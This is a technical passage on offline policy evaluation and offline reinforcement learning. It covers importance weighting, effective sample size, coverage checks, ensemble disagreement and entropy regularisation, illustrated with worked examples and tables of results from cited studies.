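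Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Overfitting in Offline Policy Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, give a simple example. Action 1 always earns 1 and action 2 always earns 2. The logging policy tosses a fair coin in each context. A flexible policy maximises the importance-weighted estimate by repeating whatever the coin chose. Every logged trial then has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the predicted value is

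$$\tfrac12\,(2 \times 1) + \tfrac12\,(2 \times 2) = 3.$$

No policy can earn more than 2. In new contexts, this policy picks each action about half the time and earns about 1.5. A reward model fitted to the same log would show that action 2 is better in every context.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss at the logged contexts for problems with two actions. If the logging policy gives each action a probability of at least τ, the average loss is at least τ times the average gap between the two rewards, counting only the contexts where the objective is unstable. In the example, the bound is 0.5 × 1, which equals the actual loss. A more even logging policy allows a larger τ, which raises the bound, even though it also keeps importance weights small.

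They tested the idea with 100 training contexts, two actions and a network with 512 hidden units. Keeping the contexts and rewards fixed, they redrew the logged actions 20 times and retrained. The policy-based method learned very different policies across the draws, while the value-based method learned nearly the same one. In a second test, on 50 fresh datasets, they compared each method with one trained on the rewards of both actions in every context. With only one reward per context, the value-based method performed essentially as well as its comparison, while the policy-based method performed substantially worse.

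The 2020 version also gives figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The action is a label, which earns a reward of 2 if right and 1 if wrong, so the loss relative to the best policy equals the share of wrong labels. A "baseline" is a constant subtracted from every reward.

| Method | Loss, uniform logging | Loss, hand-crafted logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | 0.792 | 0.846 |
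| Policy-based with tuned baseline | 0.271 | 0.095 |
| Value-based | 0.143 | 0.080 |

Training with all ten rewards visible gave a loss of 0.058. A constant baseline between 1 and 2 helps because it makes the adjusted reward positive for the correct label and negative for the rest, which restores action-stability. This works for classification, but in most problems no single constant separates the best action from the others in every context.

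The comparison favours value-based methods partly because every action had reasonable coverage. The matching upper bound on a value-based policy's loss is 2/√τ times the model's root-mean-square error on the log. In the five-setting log, τ is 0.004 and the error is 0.033, so the bound is 1.04, which is more than any policy could lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reward model with one average per setting is action-stable, but the policy based on it still picks E. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that policy-based learning may do better when actions are continuous, when some have no coverage, or when the model is small and has the wrong form. They proved that the loss persists with unlimited data for a nearest-neighbour policy, but they have only experiments for neural networks.

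### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of logged trials that in effect inform the estimate for a given policy. For a log of n trials without contexts, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}(\pi) = \frac{n}{\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\beta(a)}.$$

This follows from the variance formula. A setting with logging probability β(a) has about nβ(a) trials, so σₐ² is s²/(nβ(a)), where s is the standard deviation of one reward. Substituting this value of σₐ² into the formula gives a variance of s²/ESS, the same as for an ordinary average of ESS trials.

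| Policy | Largest weight | ESS | Standard error | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always E | 250 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Even spread over A to E | 50 | 76 | 0.057 | 0.568 | 0.454 |
| Always B | 3.3 | 300 | 0.029 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Half A, half B | 1.7 | 800 | 0.018 | 0.520 | 0.525 |
| Logging policy | 1 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.517 | 0.514 |

With many contexts, practitioners compute the ESS from the importance weights of the logged trials, as (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For the policy that always picks E, this again gives (4 × 250)²/(4 × 250²) = 4. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) credits the formula to Kong in 1992, while *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, credits Kish in 1965.

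*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes an ESS of 500 from 10,000 trials to mean that 95% of the data is irrelevant to the new policy, but this is only a loose reading. If the new policy is spread evenly over the five settings, all 1,000 trials have some weight, but the ESS is 76 because the four trials of E have weights of 50 each.

A low effective sample size (ESS) is common in sequential problems, where the weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step. Splitting evenly between A and B gives an ESS of 80% of the log for one decision, but only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, for 20 independent decisions of this kind. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an ESS between 1.0 and 2.1 on 500 patients for every policy tested except the clinicians' own. In the stroke study,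 the ESS was 93.6 for 44,894 patients.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites a common rule that the ESS should be at least 10% of the log. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) instead required an ESS of at least 200 on a validation set of about 3,000 sepsis patients, which is less than 7%. A fixed minimum is easier to justify because the standard error depends on the ESS, not on its share of the log. With a reward standard deviation of 0.5, an ESS of 200 gives a standard error of 0.035.

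A low effective sample size (ESS) casts doubt on importance-weighted estimates in particular. Lee et al. point out that ESS is not the sample size behind a fitted value model, because such a model can borrow information from similar patients. That information may be wrong, however.

The ESS can also be high when the prediction is wrong. In the coin-toss example, every logged trial has the same weight, 2, so the ESS computed from the log equals the full number of trials, even though the prediction is 3 and the true value is about 1.5. The formula with π and β gives an ESS of half the number of logged trials, which still looks acceptable.

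Avoiding a few bad contexts has a similar effect. Suppose 950 patients have an outcome of 1 and 50 severely ill patients have an outcome of −10 under any treatment. A new policy repeats the logged treatment for the 950 and picks an untried one for the 50. The 50 then get a weight of zero and drop out of the estimate. If the estimate divides by the total weight, as many do to reduce noise, it comes to 1 with an ESS of 950, while the true value is 0.45.

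Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill warn that such a policy can look equally good on a separate validation set, because it avoids the same sort of patient there. In their tumour-treatment simulator, the validation estimates for two existing methods were too high by 25 and 31 points, averaged over five runs that varied widely. The scale runs from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy found by online learning.

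Clipping or smoothing the weights raises the ESS without adding data. Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared five language-model configurations on 4,961 prompts. Smoothing raised the ESS from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, about the same as chance. For configurations that differed meaningfully from the logging one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were typical of the new configuration.

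They derive a limit on precision that smoothing cannot improve. Take any region that contains a share p of the new policy's choices and a share q of the log. The standard error is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,p}{\sqrt{q\,n}},$$

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the reward in that region. For the policy that always picks E, p is 1 and q is 0.004, so the limit is 0.5/√4 = 0.25, exactly the standard error in the table. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only if at least 70% of it falls in the region typical of the new policy, a threshold they set for about 5,000 prompts and differences of around 0.02.

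### Large weights and missing trials

The largest importance weight shows whether one trial dominates the estimate. Lee et al. scaled the weights to average 1, and one policy's largest weight was 499.9 out of a total of 500, so its estimate was almost entirely the outcome of one patient. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends also reporting the 99th percentile, which shows whether the problem goes beyond a single extreme trial.

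Neither figure detects choices with no trials, because only logged trials have weights. Suppose a policy picks B 80% of the time and a new setting, F, the other 20%. Its largest weight is 0.8/0.3, about 2.7, and its ESS is 300. The average weight reveals the gap, because it is only 0.8 when it should be close to 1. This check would also flag the coin-toss policy, whose weights average 2, but not the policy that always picks E, whose weights average exactly 1.

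A more direct check is to run the new policy on the logged contexts and compute the share of its choices that have no logged counterpart. This share is 20% for the policy that sometimes picks F. It would be 5% for the policy that avoids severely ill patients, but the whole problem lies in that 5%, so the share should be broken down by where the missing choices fall. For E the share is zero because the log has four trials of it, but counting choices with fewer than, say, 30 trials gives 100%.

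With continuous contexts, no two cases match exactly, so the count depends on how close a logged trial has to be to qualify. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill count trials within a fixed distance. They rejected using the k nearest trials because even those may be far away and give a false impression of coverage.

Leverage scores measure coverage in terms of the features a model uses. For the straight-line model from the previous section, with n logged settings spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the leverage is 4/n at x = 0.4 and 148/n at x = 1, which correctly marks x = 1 as remote. But leverage converts into a standard error only if the model has the right form. With a million trials, the leverage at x = 1 is about 0.00015, which suggests a tiny error, but the line is still about 1.9 too high there.

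### Disagreement between models

Another check is to resample the logged trials with replacement many times, fit a model to each sample and see how much the predictions differ. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the variance of the predictions and recommends treating it as an approximate measure of uncertainty, not a complete test for unfamiliar inputs. The resampled success rates have a standard deviation of 0.22 for E, which had three successes in four trials, and 0.02 for A.

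Disagreement can identify unfamiliar cases well. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it on simulated robots whose tasks lay inside or outside the range of the training data. Disagreement was 13 times as large outside that range as inside it when the tasks differed in friction, and four times as large when they differed in target speed.

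But the models in an ensemble can agree and all be wrong. If E had succeeded in all four trials, every resample would give a rate of 1.00 and the disagreement would be zero. With plentiful data, the straight-line models also share an error at x = 1, because every resample gives nearly the same line.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets out the general reason. Write the prediction of model j as

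$$\hat r_j = r + c + u_j,$$

where c is an error that all the models share and uⱼ is specific to one of them. Disagreement depends on the differences between predictions, and c cancels out of every difference. Adding more models averages away the uⱼ but leaves c untouched. The paper concludes that the models' own scores cannot reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. Large disagreement can conversely be harmless, if the individual errors are independent and the average prediction is accurate. Using an ensemble to lower risky predictions has the same limits as using one to find them.

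### Comparing the prediction with the best logged value

The simplest check is to compare the predicted value with what was achieved in the log. In the coin-toss example, the prediction of 3 must be wrong because it exceeds the largest reward ever recorded. For a value function with rewards of at most r_max, no true value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so diverging estimates are easy to catch.

Most errors stay within these limits. E's predicted success rate of 0.75 is possible, but it is 0.20 above the best rate among the settings with at least 80 trials. A gap that large needs an explanation, such as a reason to expect the new setting to work better. It does not prove an error, because the best setting can be better than anything in the log, as it is in the straight-line example. The check also misses a setting with a predicted rate of 0.54 and a true rate of 0.30, because 0.54 is below the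 best rate of 0.55.

### Error that more logging does not remove

In *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of ad ranking at Meta, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues separate error that shrinks with more data from error that does not. Auctions, filters and business rules act after the ranking model, so nobody can log the probability of showing a particular ad. The researchers therefore fit a reward model to past clicks and use it to predict the click rate of the ads each candidate policy would have shown.

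To measure coverage, they train a classifier to tell which policy produced a given pairing of user and ad, with equal numbers of examples from the logging policy and each candidate. If the true probability that a pairing came from the logging policy is below a threshold τ, the pairing belongs to the candidate's "cold-start" region. The cold-start mass μ is the share of the candidate's choices in that region. With rewards between 0 and 1, N candidates and m contexts for evaluation, the error in a candidate's predicted value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

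$$\text{(model error outside the region)} + \mu(\tau) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This leaves out a small allowance for chance in training. A larger log reduces the first term if the model can represent the truth, and more evaluation contexts reduce the last. The middle term depends only on the policies, so running the old system longer doesn't change it. Raising τ enlarges the region, while lowering it makes the model's error outside the region harder to control.

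More data from the logging policy can help evaluate any choice except those the policy never makes. At τ = 0.1, a policy that always picks E has a cold-start mass of 1, but a log a hundred times as long would contain 400 trials of E, enough to estimate its value well enough. A longer log therefore justifies a smaller τ, and only the cold-start mass that remains as τ approaches zero requires new experiments.

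Malmir and colleagues turn the bound into a rule for very large logs. Under this rule, one accepts the offline winner if twice the largest cold-start mass is below the loss one can tolerate, and otherwise runs a live A/B test. Their simulations suggest the rule is very cautious. They ran 350 trials, each with 70,000 logged ad views, and grouped the trials by overlap between the logging policy and the candidates. The middle columns describe a reward model trained on the log without reweighting.

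| Overlap | Average cold-start mass | Picked the best candidate | Average loss from the pick | Twice the mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 67% | 0.0044 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 25% | 87% | 0.0006 | 0.50 |
| High | 12% | 96% | 0.0003 | 0.24 |

The losses are far below the bound because the bound allows for completely wrong predictions on every cold-start pairing. The mass is still a good indicator of risk, since accuracy falls steadily as the mass rises.

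On live traffic, with five candidates whose click rates came from an A/B test, the same model picked the best one in 36% of 50 subsamples, compared with 20% for random choice. The best of the six methods picked it in 44%. The candidates were so close that, with the researchers' own reweighted model, the predicted order of the top two reversed in 24 of the subsamples. The researchers recommend a live test in such cases.

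The estimates of cold-start mass and ESS are only as good as the classifier behind them. When Malmir and colleagues hid the three ad features from the classifier one after another, the estimated ESS rose from 59% of the log to 69%, 81% and then 100%. With all three hidden, the classifier had only user features, which were the same under every policy, so it gave every logged trial equal weight. The average error in the estimated cold-start mass grew from 0.16 to 0.39, and importance weighting picked the best candidate in 27% of trials instead of 62%. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, which a practitioner can measure without knowing the true values, also fell. But low accuracy can mean either that the policies are similar or that the features that distinguish them are missing.

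## Penalising concentration with an entropy term

An unrestricted search puts all its probability on one setting. One remedy is to lower a policy's score as its entropy, the usual measure of spread, falls. This penalty comes from online reinforcement learning, where it keeps a learner trying different actions. Offline, it flattens narrow false peaks in the learned objective, but it does not depend on how much data each setting has. In the five-setting example, the new policy is worse than the old one at every penalty strength. Recent experiments suggest that the penalty works better when another part of the method restricts the policy to choices that the log supports.

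### The policy that maximises value plus entropy

For a finite set of settings, the entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

where the logarithm is natural and settings with zero probability contribute nothing. Entropy is 0 for a policy that always picks the same setting. Its maximum is log n, which an even spread over n settings reaches. With five settings the maximum is 1.61. The logging policy in the example has an entropy of 0.96, and an even split between A and B has 0.69.

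The search now maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) + \tau H(\pi),$$

where the temperature τ sets the weight of the entropy term. This is Thomas and Brunskill's general recipe with λ = τ and negative entropy as the measure of complexity. "Entropy penalty" and "entropy bonus" are two names for the same term.

The best policy follows from the slope of J. With respect to π(a), the slope is r̂(a) − τ log π(a) − τ. As π(a) approaches zero, this slope grows without limit, so giving a neglected setting a little probability always raises the score, and the best policy uses every setting. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one setting to another cannot raise the score, so the slope must be the same for all of them. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives

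$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(\hat r(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(\hat r(b)/\tau)}.$$

J is concave, so this is its only maximum. The formula is again the softmax function, applied to the predictions divided by τ. *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) states the same result and gives the maximum value of J as τ log Σ exp(r̂(a)/τ).

The ratio of two settings' probabilities, π(a)/π(b), is exp((r̂(a) − r̂(b))/τ), so a setting whose predicted reward is higher by τ is about 2.7 times as likely. The temperature τ therefore has the same units as the reward. Switching from dollars to cents when measuring revenue requires multiplying τ by 100 to keep the same policy, and a temperature from one system may have a quite different effect in another.

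### Entropy and the five-setting log

At τ = 0.1, E is 7.4 times as likely as C because its predicted value is 0.20 higher. The table shows the effect of other temperatures. The predicted values do not include the entropy term.

| Temperature | Probability of E | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain search) | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.740 | 0.309 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.684 | 0.360 |
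| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.623 | 0.411 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.588 | 0.439 |
| No limit (even spread) | 0.20 | 0.568 | 0.454 |

Raising the temperature reduces the overestimation from 0.45 to 0.114 and improves the true value at every step. But every policy in the table does worse than the logging policy, which earns 0.514.

The formula for π(a) contains the predictions and τ but no trial counts. A and D both have a logged success rate of 0.50, so at τ = 0.1 each gets 5.8% of the choices, although A has 600 trials and D has 16. If A and E swapped trial counts and kept their logged rates, the policy would not change. The policy's effective sample size in the actual log is only 8.

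A higher temperature moves the policy towards an even spread, wherever the data are. An even spread gives D and E 40% of the choices between them, on the strength of 20 trials. The logging policy gave them 2%. (A penalty measured from the logging policy would pull their share back towards 2%.)

The effect of the entropy term also depends on the number of settings. Suppose the system had 995 further settings, each with a predicted rate of 0.50. At τ = 0.1, E's share of choices would fall from 70% to 1.2%, which would nearly eliminate the damage from E's error. But 98% of choices would go to the new settings, so the policy would perform about as well as those settings do on average.

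### Narrow spikes and wide plateaus

Entropy is more useful on a continuous scale, where a learned objective can have a false peak much narrower than any real one. The sum in the definition becomes an integral. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) policy with standard deviation s, the entropy is log s + 1.42, so doubling s adds 0.69τ to the score. Unlike the entropy of a finite set, this entropy can be negative, as it is at s = 0.1, where it equals −0.88.

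Suppose the learned objective contains a false spike of height h and width w, with the shape h exp(−(x − c)²/(2w²)). A policy that always picks c has an error of h. A Gaussian policy centred on c also makes choices on either side of the spike, and its average error is

$$\int \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-c)^2/(2s^2)}\;h\,e^{-(x-c)^2/(2w^2)}\,dx = h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

With s = 0.1, a spike of width 0.02 keeps 20% of its height, a bump of width 0.1 keeps 71%, and one of width 0.5 keeps 98%.

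Suppose the true objective is the earlier curve f(x) = 1 − 4(x − 0.5)², which peaks at 1 when x = 0.5, and the learned objective matches it except for a false spike at x = 0.8, with height 0.6 and width 0.02. A search for the best single point picks the spike, which has a predicted value of 1.24 and a true value of 0.64. A Gaussian policy of width s = 0.1 has a predicted value of about 0.72 when centred on the spike and 0.96 when centred on the true peak. A search over policies of this width therefore settles almost exactly on the true peak, where the true expected value is 0.96. This is 4s², or 0.04, below the maximum because the policy sometimes misses the peak. With an entropy term at τ = 0.08, this width is optimal on the true curve.

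The Gaussian shape provides part of this protection. A policy that could take any shape would have the softmax density, proportional to exp(r̂(x)/τ). At τ = 0.08, it would put about 60% of its probability on the false spike and the rest around the true peak, for a true value of about 0.76. A spike one-tenth as wide would attract about 13%. Narrower spikes therefore still attract less of a flexible policy's probability, but the policy can concentrate on the spike and the true peak together, which a single Gaussian cannot do.

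Smoothing also flattens real peaks. If the best setting of a controller works only within a narrow range, a wide policy will usually choose settings outside that range. The flattening increases with the number of parameters. For round peaks, the shrinkage factor applies once per dimension, so a peak as wide as the policy keeps 71% of its height with one parameter but only 0.8% with 14.

An entropy term does little to reduce errors that span a wide range of settings. In the earlier straight-line example, the fitted line had a slope of 1.6 and kept rising after the true curve had turned down. The entropy-regularised policy has a density proportional to exp(1.6x/τ). At τ = 0.1, its average setting is 0.94, its predicted value is 1.82 and its true value is 0.22. As with the five settings, spreading the policy further helps, but even an even spread over the whole range would earn only 0.67, compared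 with the 0.83 that the old system earned by choosing evenly between 0.2 and 0.4.

What counts as an even spread also depends on whether the engineer writes the parameter as the dose or as its logarithm. Between 1 and 100 milligrams, a policy uniform in the dose chooses less than 10 milligrams 9% of the time, while a policy uniform in the logarithm does so half the time. The entropy term therefore favours different doses on the two scales, even with the same logged data and predictions.

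In sequential problems, smoothing can also affect the training targets. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) argue that the entropy term keeps the value function from depending on any single unlogged action with a high estimated value. A spread-out policy draws the next action a′ from a range of values, so one extreme estimate has less influence on the target.

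### Robustness to changes in the reward

Another argument for entropy is that it protects against rewards that turn out lower than predicted. The usual reference is a 2022 paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. For a single decision with n settings, a short calculation shows how such protection works. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then lowers the reward of each setting a by an amount δ(a), which may be negative. The opponent has a limited budget:

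$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \exp\big(\delta(a)/\tau\big) \le 1.$$

The opponent's best response is δ(a) = τ log(nπ(a)), which lowers the reward most where the policy puts most of its probability. Substituting this into the policy's average reward gives

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_a \pi(a)\big[\hat r(a)-\delta(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat r(a) + \tau H(\pi) - \tau\log n.$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so maximising predicted value plus entropy is the same as maximising the value after the opponent's worst permitted change.

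The guarantee covers only errors that fit within the opponent's budget. The opponent can cut any one setting by at most τ log n, which is 0.16 for five settings at τ = 0.1, but E's prediction is too high by 0.45. A higher temperature allows a larger cut at E, but the average cut across all settings can never be positive. The predictions in the five-setting log are too high by 0.114 on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover the actual errors at any temperature.

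### Arguments about using entropy offline

Thomas and Brunskill mention a penalty on nearly deterministic policies. It comes from a 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues, who combined it with a weighted importance-sampling estimate to search for a policy. The search was one step of an algorithm that guaranteed improvement with high confidence, which requires much more data than finding a policy that is usually better.

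Thomas and Brunskill left the penalty out of their own method. Their estimator relies mainly on an approximate model of the environment when a policy is far from the logged ones, and in a simulated advertising problem they found that this made regularisation unnecessary. But with only two or four logged episodes, their search produced worse policies than the approximate model alone.

An entropy term is used online mainly to encourage exploration. Exploration cannot add data to a fixed log, which is one reason to drop the term offline. The builders of an advertising system, discussed later, removed it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a different reason why the term is rare offline. Spreading the policy can make it choose actions that the log does not contain, and the value function may overestimate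 those actions.

The training targets show how this can happen. With the entropy term included, the target for Q̂(s, a) in a problem with finitely many actions is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\tau\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\hat Q(s',a')/\tau\big).$$

The sum covers all actions, logged or not. The expression multiplied by γ is never smaller than the largest Q̂(s′, a′), so one inflated estimate still raises the target at least as much as it does in Q-learning. The expression can exceed the largest estimate by up to τ log n. With five actions, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, these additions can total almost 16 over a long run. They come from the entropy bonus, so a practitioner should subtract them before comparing the predicted return with the returns in the log.

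Exploration can still apply offline, because the policy determines which actions the algorithm evaluates during training. If the policy settles on one action early, the algorithm may never evaluate a better one nearby. Spreading the policy across more actions lets the algorithm evaluate more of them, although its estimates still come from the log.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the entropy term with a diffusion policy, a neural network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Such a policy can represent several separate groups of good actions. They varied the entropy weight on 11 standard simulated-robot tasks and averaged each result over five training runs. The scores below use the benchmark's normalised scale, where higher is better.

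| Task | Weight 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, large maze, diverse log | 73.7 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| Robot hand with pen, cloned log | 57.9 | 66.3 | 61.8 | 56.5 |
| Kitchen-complete | 80.6 | 82.3 | 77.6 | 54.4 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 74.6 | 78.0 | 74.9 | 74.7 |

An entropy weight of 0.01 did better than no entropy on 10 of the 11 tasks. A weight of 0.1 still did better on eight, but the score on Kitchen-complete, a simulated robot-arm task, fell by 26 points. The researchers note that random actions do more harm in tasks that need precise control, and that constant exploration can hurt when the log has little variety.

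In another version, a small network set a separate entropy weight for each state, because some states have much more varied data than others. Training adjusted these weights automatically to keep the entropy near a chosen minimum. This version averaged 80.4 over the 11 tasks. On the two pen tasks it scored 78.5 and 79.8, compared with 60.9 and 57.9 without the entropy term.

The entropy term was one of three safeguards. The training also imitated the logged actions and used pessimistic estimates from a group of 64 value networks. On the four maze tasks, adding entropy at a weight of 0.01 raised the average score from 81.5 to 85.2. With the entropy term in place, increasing the number of value networks from 2 to 64 raised the average from 63.3 to 85.2. These experiments support combining a small entropy weight with pessimism, but they do not test whether the entropy term can replace pessimism.

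Nguyen and colleagues also tested their version of the entropy term alongside a pessimistic value estimate. Their method also has a second term, which raises the probability of the logged actions. They switched the two terms on and off for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using a log that was half expert and half mediocre.

| Terms used | Return achieved | Average predicted value |
|---|---|---|
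| Neither | 109.6 | 453.2 |
| Entropy only | 107.3 | 267.1 |
| Logged actions only | 111.0 | 258.9 |
| Both | 112.9 | 373.4 |

The two columns use different scales, so the difference between them does not measure overestimation. Entropy alone reduced the predicted values by 41%, but the policy performed slightly worse. The entropy term helped only in combination with the term that favoured logged actions. The four returns are close together and come from a single dataset, so they are weak evidence for either term.

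### Entropy within the log's support

Restricting the search in the five-setting example to settings with at least 30 trials leaves A, B and C. Plain maximisation then picks C, which has a true rate of 0.520. With an entropy term at τ = 0.02, the policy picks C 59% of the time, B 36% and A 5%, for a true rate of 0.530. At τ = 0.1 the rate is 0.526. All three rates are higher than the logging policy's 0.514. Most of the improvement over the earlier search comes from excluding E. Entropy adds a little because C's lead over B in the log was only 0.01, too small to justify ignoring B.

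Xiao and colleagues built a method on this combination. Their "in-sample softmax" is the target above with the sum restricted to actions that the logging policy takes with non-zero probability in that state:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\tau\log\!\!\sum_{a':\,\beta(a'\mid s')>0}\!\!\exp\big(\hat Q(s',a')/\tau\big).$$

The corresponding policy gives each supported action a probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s, a)/τ) and every other action zero. How often the logging policy chose an action makes no difference, as long as it sometimes did. This lets the new policy move away from a poor logging policy, but the support restriction alone would not exclude E, which has four trials. In the five-setting log, the in-sample softmax gives the same policy as the ordinary softmax.

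The restricted sum is also easier to compute, because it equals the average of exp(Q̂(s′, a′)/τ)/β(a′ | s′) over actions drawn from the logging policy. An algorithm can therefore update its policy using only logged actions. It needs to estimate β only for those actions, where the estimate is most reliable. Xiao and colleagues prove that for finite problems the updates converge, and that the result approaches the best supported policy as τ goes to zero. In their neural-network version, the policy can still produce unlogged actions early in training.

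The first test used a small grid of four rooms, where an agent must find the shortest route to a goal. Every action value was deliberately set too high at the start, so that unlogged actions would look attractive. With expert, random and incomplete logs, the method found the same policy as a reference algorithm that excluded unlogged actions by counting. Ordinary Q-learning on the same logs did poorly and sometimes failed completely. On four simulated robots, the method matched or beat competing algorithms on most logs, including the mixed ones. But these tests compare complete algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of entropy.

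Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Tsallis Regularization*, replace ordinary entropy with a family of measures called Tsallis entropies. The best-known member is ½ Σ π(a)(1 − π(a)). It leads to a "sparsemax" policy,

$$\pi(a) = \max\big(0,\ \hat r(a)/\tau - \psi\big),$$

where ψ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Settings with low enough predictions get zero probability, while softmax always leaves them some. This is useful if poor predictions mark the settings to avoid. In the five-setting log, the setting to avoid has the highest prediction. At τ = 0.1, sparsemax puts all the probability on E, and it does so at any temperature up to 0.2.

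Zhu and colleagues used the Tsallis family in two algorithms. The one based on Tsallis entropy did well only with expert logs. On the Hopper task with expert data, it scored 110.3, compared with 103.4 for the in-sample softmax. With data from a learner's earlier attempts, it scored only 26.7, compared with 92.1 for the softmax. They attribute part of this failure to an awkward policy formula that could cause numerical problems and lose the zero probabilities. Their other algorithm uses a Tsallis measure of the distance from the logged behaviour, and it had the best score on 8 of 12 datasets.

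### The LASER experiments

The most direct evidence on entropy within the support comes from experiments with *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026). The method first trains a network, the decoder, to turn random points in a ball into actions like those in the log. A second network then learns which points to choose by maximising predicted value plus entropy over the points in the ball. If the decoder is accurate, every point produces an action that the log supports, so the second network can search the whole ball.

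A two-dimensional navigation task illustrates the need for both the support restriction and the entropy term. An agent starts in one of two areas at the bottom of a map and has to get past walls to a target at the top. Without the support restriction, the policy chose unlogged actions with unreliable values and failed. With the restriction but no entropy term, the policy became almost deterministic, and agents starting on the left moved up and got stuck against a wall. The policy did maximise the learned value function, but that function had a false maximum among the actions the decoder could produce.

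The researchers then tried adding noise to the actions in the training targets, a common way of smoothing a value function. This removed the false maximum, but the policy stayed almost deterministic and still performed poorly. With the entropy term, the policy sampled a wider range of supported actions during training, the value function improved, and agents got around the wall. Because the task is small and hand-built, it shows how the failure can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

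A broader test used OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. It covered four environments with five tasks each, and every task had a clean and a noisy log, which made 40 settings. The robots had to walk through a maze, move one or two cubes, or manipulate several objects in a scene. LASER used the same temperature everywhere. It came within 5% of the best average success rate in 34 of the 40 settings and succeeded every time in 13. Its average success rate was between 11.8 and 47.5 percentage points higher than that of six other methods. On five harder puzzle tasks, it averaged 79%, against 48% for the next best method.

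There were exceptions. On one scene task with a clean log, LASER succeeded 58% of the time, while a competing method with a Gaussian policy and an entropy term succeeded every time. On another, LASER never succeeded with either log. All the methods also shared some environment-specific settings, including a pessimistic adjustment to the value estimates that was active in 30 of the 40 cases. Each result comes from only three training runs.

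A comparison in the paper's appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of entropy. It tests three methods on the 20 cube settings, and all three restrict the policy to the decoder's ball. The first only maximises predicted value. The second, ReFORM, is an earlier method that has no entropy term but spreads the policy as a side effect. When a point is about to leave the ball, ReFORM cancels the outward part of its movement, so a point heading straight out stops. Many points therefore stop before gathering in one place. The third method is LASER. The figures below are the reported success rates, averaged over the five tasks in each group.

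| Task and log | No entropy | ReFORM (implicit) | LASER (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, clean | 68% | 93% | 98% |
| One cube, noisy | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Two cubes, clean | 51% | 65% | 77% |
| Two cubes, noisy | 43% | 32% | 67% |
| All 20 settings | 58% | 72% | 86% |

Explicit entropy did best or tied for best in every group. The implicit version helped on average but did worse than no entropy with two cubes and noisy logs. But LASER also trains its policy by a different method, adjoint matching, which avoids sending gradients back through every step of the network. In a separate test on one task, adjoint matching performed better and more consistently than ordinary gradients, so some of LASER's advantage over the version without entropy may come from the training method.

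The useful range of temperatures is also uncertain, because the researchers measured it on only one two-cube task. They report the inverse temperature, so a larger number means weaker regularisation. With the clean log, the success rate was 50% at an inverse temperature of 3, 78% at 5, 89% at 10, 79% at 20 and 30% at 30. With the noisy log, it was still 83% at 30. They suggest that noisy data cover more actions and so leave fewer false peaks in the value function. The range from 5 to 20 corresponds to temperatures of 0.2 to 0.05, but these are not comparable with τ in the five-setting example, because LASER rescales the slopes of its value function to an average size of 1 before applying the temperature.

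The same task shows what can happen when a policy spreads beyond the support. QAM, a rival method, keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour. When the researchers mixed uniformly random actions into the data QAM imitates, its success rate fell from 83% to 38% with 3% random actions and to 9% with 10%. This is only one task, but the result agrees with Zhang, Luo and colleagues' warning about unlogged actions.

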